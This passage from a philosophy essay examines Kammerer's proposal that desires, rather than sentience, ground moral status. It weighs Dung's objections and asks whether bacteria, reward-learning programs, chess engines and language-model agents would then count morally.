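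Chalmers also thinks that a conscious creature with no pleasures or pains would still have full moral status, and that having goals it cares about, even without emotion, would be enough. But he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie with the same goals. This fits Kammerer's suspicion that desires seem to matter partly because we picture a conscious subject who has them. Chalmers's tentative explanation is that things can be genuinely meaningful only to a conscious being.

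Kammerer grants that someone who rejects materialism can resist the argument from justification by holding that experience is just as introspection presents it. Chalmers, who has long argued against materialism, can give this reply, but a materialist who agrees with him about the trolley needs another reason to think that the state we call pain is much worse than the one in Piotr's twin.

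## If desires replace sentience, do bacteria and simple AI systems count morally?

Kammerer thinks that whether an animal or a machine is conscious is often a question without an answer, however much science learns. His argument from indeterminacy, which builds on work by David Papineau, Peter Carruthers and Jonathan Birch, goes roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, nothing in us fits the description that introspection gives of conscious experience.
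2. So if the word "consciousness" refers to anything, it refers to whatever real process goes along with our introspective reports of experience.
3. That process has many properties at once, some to do with what it does and others to do with what it is made of.
4. Other animals and machines have processes that share some of these properties and lack others.
5. Nothing determines which of the properties a process needs in order to count as conscious, so for many creatures there is no fact of the matter. We can only decide how to use the word.
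6. Whether a creature has moral status can't depend on an arbitrary decision about a word.
7. So sentience can't be what separates creatures with moral status from the rest.

In his 2024 reply to Dung, Kammerer supposes that the global neuronal workspace theory is roughly right, so that you are conscious of something when your brain broadcasts information about it to many of its systems at once, such as those for speech and decisions. In humans, this broadcasting is also a certain kind of activity in the frontal cortex. Both are present whenever we report an experience, so we can't tell from our reports which one "consciousness" refers to. He then considers a machine that broadcasts information in the same way but has no cortex. The machine is conscious if the word refers to the broadcasting, but not if it refers to the neural activity. Kammerer thinks no fact about the machine or about us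 determines which is right.

Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi recently concluded in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious and that we should not treat it as if it were. The neuroscientist Fleming (2026) disputes part of their reasoning in *Unconscious by default?*. If Kammerer is right, some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "conscious".

Someone who rejects materialism can avoid the problem by saying that consciousness is an extra property, which a creature either has or lacks. Integrated information theory, which some people count as materialist, also gives a definite answer for every system. But it implies that some very simple networks would be more conscious than a human, so Kammerer concludes that consciousness as the theory defines it is unlikely to be what determines moral status.

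Step 6 is a moral premise, and people who think there are no objective moral facts may reject it. Dung accepts it where the indeterminacy is widespread. He cites Birch's attempt to find rules for treating creatures that are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. Every rule Birch considered treated them too much like conscious creatures or too much like non-conscious ones.

### What the word refers to

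Dung replies that step 2 leaves out one way that words get their reference. We pick out water as a clear, odourless liquid that freezes at zero degrees, and the word then covers everything with the same chemical structure, including samples that don't fit the description. Dung thinks our shared ideas about consciousness could fix what "consciousness" refers to in the same way. He gives three examples of these ideas: a being that reports an object is usually conscious of it, a system that only looks up its answers in a table isn't conscious, and a brain as complex as ours is normally enough for consciousness. If most of our ideas turn out to be about what a system does, "consciousness" refers to something like broadcasting, and the machine without a cortex is conscious.

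This answer relies on *type-A physicalism*, the view that someone who knew all the physical facts could in principle work out the facts about consciousness, just as they could work out facts about life or the economy. *Type-B physicalists* deny this, though they agree that consciousness is physical. Dung thinks the argument from indeterminacy works only against type-B physicalism. Since that view is contentious and almost all ethicists believe consciousness matters, he would rather give up type-B physicalism. He adds that type-A physicalists can still accept that introspection misleads us, provided our concept of consciousness doesn't come from introspection.

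Kammerer finds that proviso very implausible, because the most influential definitions of phenomenal consciousness all appeal to introspection and the first-person point of view. He admits he should have stated this assumption more clearly in 2022, but argues that Dung's answer fails even if we grant the proviso.

Dung suggested that we think of consciousness as usually either present or absent, and that this helps the word refer to something definite. Kammerer imagines identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as "Bob" and avoid appearing together. Someone who meets them thinks of Bob as one man, who is either in the room or not, but this doesn't make the name refer to Elias rather than Ernest. Similarly, thinking of consciousness as one definite thing doesn't make the word refer to broadcasting rather than activity in the frontal cortex.

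According to Kammerer, our other ideas about consciousness don't help either. A healthy human brain has both properties and a look-up table has neither, so these examples don't decide between them. Intuitions that do favour one candidate conflict with each other. Block imagined the people of China organising themselves to do the work of a single brain, and many people feel that the nation as a whole would not be conscious, which favours the neural candidate. Many also feel that you would stay conscious if surgeons gradually replaced your neurons with silicon parts that did the same job, which favours broadcasting. Philosophers disagree about which intuition is stronger, so Kammerer doubts that we share any conception of consciousness precise enough to decide.

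He doesn't discuss Dung's example about reports. That example leads back to the same disagreement. It might seem to favour broadcasting, since it mentions only what a being does, but people who doubt that chatbots are conscious won't apply it to every machine that reports an object. People can share a concept and still find it hard to apply, so their disagreement doesn't prove that there is no answer. But Dung hasn't identified anything in our shared ideas that would decide the case of the machine. The argument from indeterminacy seems weaker for a dog, which has a cortex and may well broadcast information much as we do.

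Dung also accepts that consciousness has some borderline cases, but he expects them to be rare and thinks they do no harm, because moral facts have borderline cases anyway. Suppose you ought to give ten dollars a month to charity but have no obligation to give a million. A single extra cent can hardly end the obligation, so for some amounts there is no fact about whether you ought to give them. He adds that if physicalism is true, every plausible ground of moral status, including preferences and rationality, has borderline cases.

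Kammerer doesn't answer this in his 2024 reply. He may not need to worry about rare borderline cases of consciousness, because there he requires only that consciousness be determinate "in most cases". But Dung's point about preferences also applies to the desires that Kammerer wants to put in place of sentience.

### Is desire any more definite?

In 2022 Kammerer claimed that desire avoids both of his arguments against consciousness. A state is a desire because of its role in guiding a creature, so there will be a fact about whether a snail wants to reach a lettuce leaf, even if we never find out.

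Some readers have applied both arguments to desire itself. A functional definition of desire is still vague, since it leaves open how much guidance is enough and whether a plant that bends towards the light wants to reach it. Kammerer can reply that this is a smaller problem than the one with "Bob", where we don't know which of two men we are talking about. "Tall" is vague too, but we know what sort of measurement is relevant.

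"Desire" may be more like "Bob" than Kammerer suggests. It could refer to a tendency to act, a pull on attention, an emotion, or a judgement that something is worth pursuing. These often occur together in people but separately in simple creatures and machines, as broadcasting and frontal activity do. Choosing one as the real meaning of "desire" looks very much like the arbitrary decision about a word that Kammerer wanted to avoid.

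Kammerer prefers ethical concepts that come in degrees, so he could ask how much each of these states matters without first deciding which of them is desire. But someone who bases ethics on consciousness can do the same with broadcasting and similar processes. In his 2022 paper, Dung argued that illusionism casts doubt on the idea that consciousness is a single, all-or-nothing property. If desire and consciousness both come in many kinds and degrees, indeterminacy gives us little reason to prefer one to the other.

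The argument from justification raises a different difficulty. Our own desires seem important partly because they seem felt, as hunger and fear do, and an unconscious desire may seem no more important than an unconscious pain. Kammerer answers that whatever reasons we have for valuing desires will survive if we remove everything phenomenal from the concept of desire. That is true, but it leaves open how many reasons will remain. The one he offers is that a creature's desire for something makes that thing matter to it. His own verdict on Piotr's twin suggests that this reason is weaker when the desire isn't felt.

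### From a bacterium to a person who cares

The overextension objection is that if desires are enough for moral status and don't have to be felt, a great many things may have it. Some of the support for this objection comes from Kammerer himself, who cites Pamela Lyon and Franz Kuchling's view that even bacteria value some states of affairs positively or negatively.

Many bacteria swim towards food and away from poisons. A typical one compares the concentration of sugar around it now with that of a few seconds ago. If the level is rising, it keeps going; otherwise, it soon tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Something in the cell guides it towards sugar, which is roughly what the functional definition of desire requires. We could exclude bacteria by requiring that a desire represent its object. But it is hard to say what counts as representing, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong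 ask whether even a bacterial membrane represents the threats it balances.

A simple reward-learning program meets the definition about as easily. Suppose such a program controls a simulated mouse in a maze. It tries moves at random, receives a numerical reward whenever the mouse reaches the cheese, and adjusts itself to make the moves that led there more likely. After enough runs, the mouse goes straight to the cheese. It is less clear what the program wants, because the reward is a signal that changes the program, and the mouse still goes to the cheese when training ends and the rewards stop.

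A chess program is another candidate, since it weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong use it to question Birch's evidence for sentience in hermit crabs, which trade off electric shocks against the quality of their shells. They argue that a system may make such trade-offs without being conscious. That gives someone who bases ethics on sentience a reason to exclude the chess program, but Kammerer can't exclude it for that reason.

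A language-model agent is harder to classify. If you ask one to book a train ticket, it may make a plan, try a second website when the first one fails, and write that it wants to help. It pursues a distant goal more flexibly than the bacterium does, but that goal comes from your request. Its claim to want to help is weak evidence of a desire, because it learned to use such words from human writing.

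The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* proposes that complex desires about the world have to be built out of simpler ones. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, and perhaps today's language models, seem to lack this structure, which would explain why we feel that they don't really care about anything. This requirement may exclude some AI systems, but it doesn't exclude bacteria, whose simple strivings are a plausible example of what complex desires are built from.

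Kammerer thinks that caring about something matters more than having the most basic desires. He takes his idea of caring from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman who cares about an old pear tree, for example, wants it to thrive in its own way and wants to go on wanting this. Kammerer thinks that many kinds and degrees of desire lie between the most basic desires and caring, and that they vary along several dimensions, but he says little about what the dimensions are. One creature might, for example, want something more intensely than another but understand less clearly what it wants.

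This is Kammerer's answer, as far as he gives one, to the worry about simple creatures. A bacterium may count a little, but far less than a person. Levy gives some independent support for such a scale by arguing that many consciousness-based accounts can't explain why moral status seems to vary across and within species. Kammerer's scale also avoids a sharp line between creatures that matter and creatures that don't. But his definition of caring doesn't mention feeling, so a machine that wanted something to thrive and wanted to keep that desire would rank near the top.

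Another option is to require more of a desire before it counts. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that if satisfying desires is good for a creature, then some beings that cannot be conscious can have lives that go well or badly. But he thinks the most plausible version of this theory counts only desires that involve affect, such as being emotionally drawn to something. He believes that affect can occur without consciousness, and he accepts that far fewer beings meet his conditions than those of earlier arguments. The bacterium and the maze program probably would not meet them.

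Requiring affect may exclude too many beings. A being with no emotions that judged a project worthwhile and planned its life around it would have no welfare of this kind. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can also give a being moral standing, even if nothing is good or bad for it. His view would include at least some such beings. Kammerer could accept either affect or autonomy as a basis for moral standing without bringing consciousness back. He would then need to explain why a trace of affect makes an insect count morally when it otherwise would not, which is close to the sharp line he hoped to avoid.

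### Many small claims

Kammerer ranks desires on a scale but doesn't say how much more the higher ones count. He says that caring matters more than the most basic desires, which could mean that one person's caring outweighs one bacterium's attraction to sugar, or that it outweighs the attractions of any number of bacteria. On the first reading, enough bacteria could outweigh a person.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show how such claims can add up, using an example about consciousness. Suppose we owe creatures concern in proportion to their capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, and an insect has at least a millionth of the human capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would count for at least as much as 10¹³ (ten trillion) people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Their well-being might then be our highest moral priority. The same arithmetic applies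 to desires. Bacteria are far more numerous than insects, so each would have to count for far less to avoid a similar result.

Sentience-based ethics also has an overextension problem. Birch treats all adult insects as candidates for sentience, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that principles in his book, and in books by Jeff Sebo and Webb Keane, have more radical consequences than the three writers draw from them. They don't say whether we should accept those consequences or reject the principles. But Birch can still exclude bacteria, because he regards claims that they are sentient as mere speculation. He thinks it would be "morally beyond the pale" to treat the choice between a dog and its bacteria as if either option were acceptable. Kammerer would surely also treat the dog with antibiotics, but he needs a way of weighing desires so that billions of frustrated bacterial desires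 don't add up to a serious objection.

The second reading would provide this, since no number of basic desires could outweigh caring. But it fits awkwardly with a gradual scale. If the steps from a bacterium to a person are all small, then at some point a slight increase in sophistication would have to act as another magic bullet, making a difference that no quantity of simpler desires could match. Kammerer could instead say that we shouldn't add up the claims of different creatures, as some moral philosophers do. This would prevent the combined claims of many insects from outweighing those of people, but he would then need another way to decide on policies that affect very many creatures.

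AI systems make the question more pressing, since anyone with enough computers can run a million copies of a program. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also consider the principle that any system capable of conscious practical deliberation at a human level deserves at least equal rights with humans. Dropping the word "conscious", as a desire-based or reason-based ethics might, would make the condition much easier for machines to meet.

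Kammerer doesn't reply directly to the overextension objection in his 2022 paper or his 2024 reply. He returns to the ethical consequences of illusionism in his book *House of Mirrors* (Kammerer 2026). He has more recently argued that desires or agency are probably not enough to make AI systems morally significant, which is the clearest sign that he takes the objection seriously. This would exclude the maze program and the language-model agent. But he then needs to explain what a dog's desires have that a machine's lack, and he can't say that the dog feels them.
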